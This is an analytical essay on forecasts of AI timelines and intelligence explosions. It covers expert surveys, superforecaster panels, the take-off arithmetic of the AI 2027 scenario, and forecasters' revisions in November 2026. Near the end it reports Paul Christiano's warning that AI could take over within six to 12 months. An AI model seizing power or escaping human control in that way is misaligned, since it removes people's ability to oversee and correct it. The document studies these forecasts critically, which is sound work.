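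The wording of a question about timelines can matter a lot. AI Impacts asks some people when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation could be automated. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated |
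|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap has narrowed from 105 years to 56, but is still three times the 18 years that respondents in 2024 expected to wait for the first milestone. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey's organizers do not know why the gap is so large.

Respondents give several pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps also require judgement. For example, if two people are certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2035 and three are certain that it will not arrive before 2100, the mean probability of arrival by 2035 is 40%, but the median is zero.

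For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The response rate was 10%, so if half of the respondents agree with a statement, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who did not reply. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that critics underestimate how robust those methods are.

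The bias could run in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. But AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster progress, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

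Earlier surveys had similar problems. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), found that experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than thirty years. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that only 31% of the people approached responded, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organized.

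A newer poll suggests that researchers disagree about what AI can already do. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 26% said recursive self-improvement with little human intervention already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. Nearly 6% thought superintelligence already existed. Some respondents must have been using the terms loosely, or thinking of narrow fields in which AI already beats the best people.

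### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewer could ask people what they meant. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

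All but two participants were comfortable discussing an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, which is far from predicting one. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the 25 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder to automate.

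The interviewers' definition may have made agreement easier. It described each generation of AI as building the next one "faster and better than the last time", but called the result exponential growth. A participant could accept exponential growth at a steady rate without accepting the rising growth rate in Ord's or Davidson's models.

Opinions depended heavily on where people worked. Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating their own jobs, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong. They have better information, but participants noted that believers are more likely to join these companies and that the companies have to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university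 risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

In a field divided like this, a survey's result depends on whom it reaches. If 90% of company researchers and 40% of academics accepted a claim, a sample drawn equally from both groups would show 65% support, while one with only one company researcher in ten would show 45%.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 14% agreed. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Because they deliberately looked for dissenters, the interviews cover the range of reasons people give well. They are a poor guide to how many people hold each view, and Field and colleagues don't claim to have measured a consensus.

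### Asking people with a track record

Few AI researchers have practised forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, also consults *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. According to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), they measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. In some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would have to grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

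The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to imagine that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Imagining a superhuman score on RE-Bench, which has much shorter tasks, made little difference because many participants already expected one.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly the physical world would change if AI research sped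 up.

These figures are fragile. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so it can shift if one person changes their answer. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR calls the results suggestive at most.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is far larger and surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Experts took time over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves, according to Murphy and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

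The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's forecast if AGI arrives this century, which that expert considered 80% likely. Allowing for the possibility that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

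Experts also gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will have had an effect comparable to the rise of humans, and a 24% chance that its effect will have been comparable to that of agriculture. These figures are high for a group that mostly expects AGI to take decades. They do not measure how fast panellists think AI would improve once it could do AI research.

In an earlier wave of the survey, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would agree, after 2030, that each of three scenarios best matched what had happened. It at first presented the answers as probabilities, which was misleading because someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will pick the fastest scenario may think that scenario has no chance of getting the most votes. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

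So far, the panel has mostly underestimated AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hardest problems of a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter on the results advised caution because the score came from only 15 problems.

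Experts also expected growth in METR's time horizons to slow down, and it did not. When the spring survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Extending the 131-day doubling time in Tadepalli's data would have given almost six hours by then. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

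Choosing superforecasters over subject experts may not make forecasts much more accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

### What Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors claim

In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that governments should urgently find out what is happening inside AI companies.

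Their case for an explosion is cautious in places. They describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, and say there is no direct evidence on how far slow steps, such as training runs, would hold back progress. They also accept that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, but think newer systems are probably close.

They calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that r stays at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, and that no other bottleneck appears. If r were 0.83, the value from computer chess, progress would slow down instead.

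The paper is a statement of position. It reports no survey and no new measurements of the strength of the loop, and people who disagreed had no reason to sign. Two of the signatories, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had also produced some of the research on which the case for an explosion depends, so the paper and that research are not independent evidence. The paper does show that the idea has serious support well beyond the forecasters who first promoted it, including from people who see companies' internal research. Signatories at AI companies also have a financial interest in how powerful the public thinks AI will be, although a call for more government scrutiny does not obviously serve that interest.

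### Old dates and recent scores

Some early forecasts have failed. In the 1960s, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, but that was an easy prediction, since few people expected such a machine by then. The 2030 limit is still four years away.

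Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. His first date is still more than a decade earlier than the medians in AI Impacts' survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, although some forecasters now consider it conservative. The 16 years between his two dates imply a fairly slow take-off. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, he would be right about the timeline, but that would be little evidence for a sudden intelligence explosion.

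In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the then-current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom cite the pair's later work when they warn that people tend to predict human-level AI "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are asked.

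Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys do not fit this pattern. In 2016 they expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task, and in 2024 they expected to wait 18. Their expected date has moved 19 years earlier instead of receding. This suggests they have been responding to what AI can do, though they may have adjusted their forecasts too much or too little.

The respondents were badly wrong about mathematics. In December 2024 the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

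That example comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that experts had underestimated it less. AI companies' leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

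Todd's own forecasts had mixed accuracy. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. Answers in mathematics and coding are easy to check, so one would expect progress there to surprise forecasters first. An explosion also requires progress in research that is harder to judge, and few old forecasts of that progress are available to score.

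### How *AI 2027* builds its take-off

*AI 2027*, which a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, makes unusually precise claims about take-off. Behind its story is a calculation with four steps:

1. Define a series of milestones, from an AI that is a superhuman coder up to superintelligence.
2. Estimate how long human researchers would need, without AI's help, to get from each milestone to the next.
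3. Estimate how many times faster AI at each milestone would make progress in algorithms.
4. Divide the human time by this multiplier, which keeps rising between one milestone and the next.

The multipliers do most of the work, as this table shows.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time needed for ten years of human-only progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 2 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 5 months |
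| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 2 days |

AI can reach later milestones in less time than earlier ones, even if the later ones would take human researchers much longer. Suppose human researchers would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and twenty years to get from there to a superintelligent one. At the multipliers in the table, the first stage would take between two and ten months, and the second between one and ten months.

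Nobody had measured multipliers close to this size, so the figures came from the team's judgement. If every multiplier is really half as large, the take-off lasts twice as long. The calculation also assumes that people can estimate what two decades of research without AI would achieve, though nobody has much experience of doing so.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal made a more technical objection to the part of the model that predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, all the doublings together take 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. Such a model can predict an early breakthrough from almost any starting point, and it assumes that doubling times shrink, which the data at the time could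 not confirm. The forecasters have since replaced it with a model that tracks the automation of coding and AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to try.

The accuracy of *AI 2027* so far varies by measure. Todd cites the forecasters' own estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 30 months after publication would happen after 33 to 43 months. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time. The scenario greatly overestimated reliability if Naam is right that the time horizons of OpenAI's agents on real research were less than 1% as long as it predicted.

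As Todd notes, the scenario was also earlier than the team's median forecast. It showed the course of events they considered most likely. All these checks concern the years before take-off, so the scenario's boldest claim, that AI would go from superhuman coding to superintelligence in less than a year, remains untested.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates within days. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, which had been moving its dates later, moved them sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them,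 had given such a researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

They infer from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the *AI 2027* scenario does not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

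They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth than in most of the matching futures. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in research taste or in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does by itself, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

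Most of these methods start from Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A result that was very unlikely under a model may also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, it would be making progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is no faster than Lifland and colleagues assume for May. They acknowledge that their hurried analysis may contain errors, but doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

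Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, was just as alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that he said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, describes Christiano's prediction that AI could take over within six to 12 months and his call for a pause until developers have made much more progress on safety. By Christiano's own economic test, a takeover that soon would be a fast take-off, which he once gave about a 30% chance.

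The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast more because of AI's progress in mathematics than because of METR's report. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicts that AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Todd's experience lends some support to this. He had expected AI to be much better at solving hard problems with known answers than at having new insights, but the gap turned out to be small. The argument's weak point is that mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, whereas AI researchers often need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works.

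Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the chess study, was more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued that AI research depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers, and the twofold speed-up that METR found is only weak evidence against this.

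Other forecasts fell in between. According to thezvi, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, "but not so far under 50%", and some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June, Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, and did not think anybody else knew it either.

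Erdil's figure is perhaps the most informative of these, because Erdil resisted the general change of mind. A one-in-five chance within about two years is far from Kokotajlo's view, but still far higher than most people would give an event that would transform the world.

### Why the forecasts are hard to weigh

Very few long-range forecasts about AI have resolved, and a single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. METR's experts gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and its superforecasters gave it 8%. If it doesn't happen, the result will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 92 to 80, which should hardly affect anyone's trust in either group. If it does happen, the result will favor the experts by 20 to 8, which is still modest evidence. It takes dozens of such questions to distinguish skill from luck. Most of the questions resolved so far concern benchmarks or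 revenue over a year or two, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

AI forecasters do not yet solve this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary questions. But the interesting questions about take-off are conditional, such as how fast progress would become if AI did all the research. AI did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier.

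The forecasters also share their sources. Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and thezvi were all responding to METR's report, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence behind the report's conclusions. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, many of them made the same mistake. Mother Jones notes that this circle is small. Cotra, who works at METR and has said that some of the evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year, is married to Christiano. Even within the circle, most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

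Selection bias affects even careful forecasting exercises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants in one public survey were mostly junior, expected powerful AI fairly soon and thought a catastrophe quite likely. People who dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion rarely take part in surveys about its timing. Financial and reputational incentives also push forecasts in different directions. Company leaders gain from high expectations, academics can lose standing by sharing them, and a forecaster who has become famous for a scenario has a reason to interpret events as confirming it.

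Past errors are a poor guide to correcting new forecasts because they run in both directions. Good and Simon expected advances decades too early, while the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2024 expected advances in mathematics decades too late. Doubling every predicted wait to correct for Good and Simon's error would have given very poor forecasts for 2025 and 2026, and halving every predicted wait now could work just as badly if shortages of chips, money or good ideas slow progress.

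The November forecasts will at least be easy to test soon. If one person gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%, its arrival by then would favour the first forecast by seven to one, and its absence would favour the second by three to one. Either result would reveal more about these methods than all the benchmark questions scored so far, provided the forecasters agree in advance on how to recognize such a researcher.
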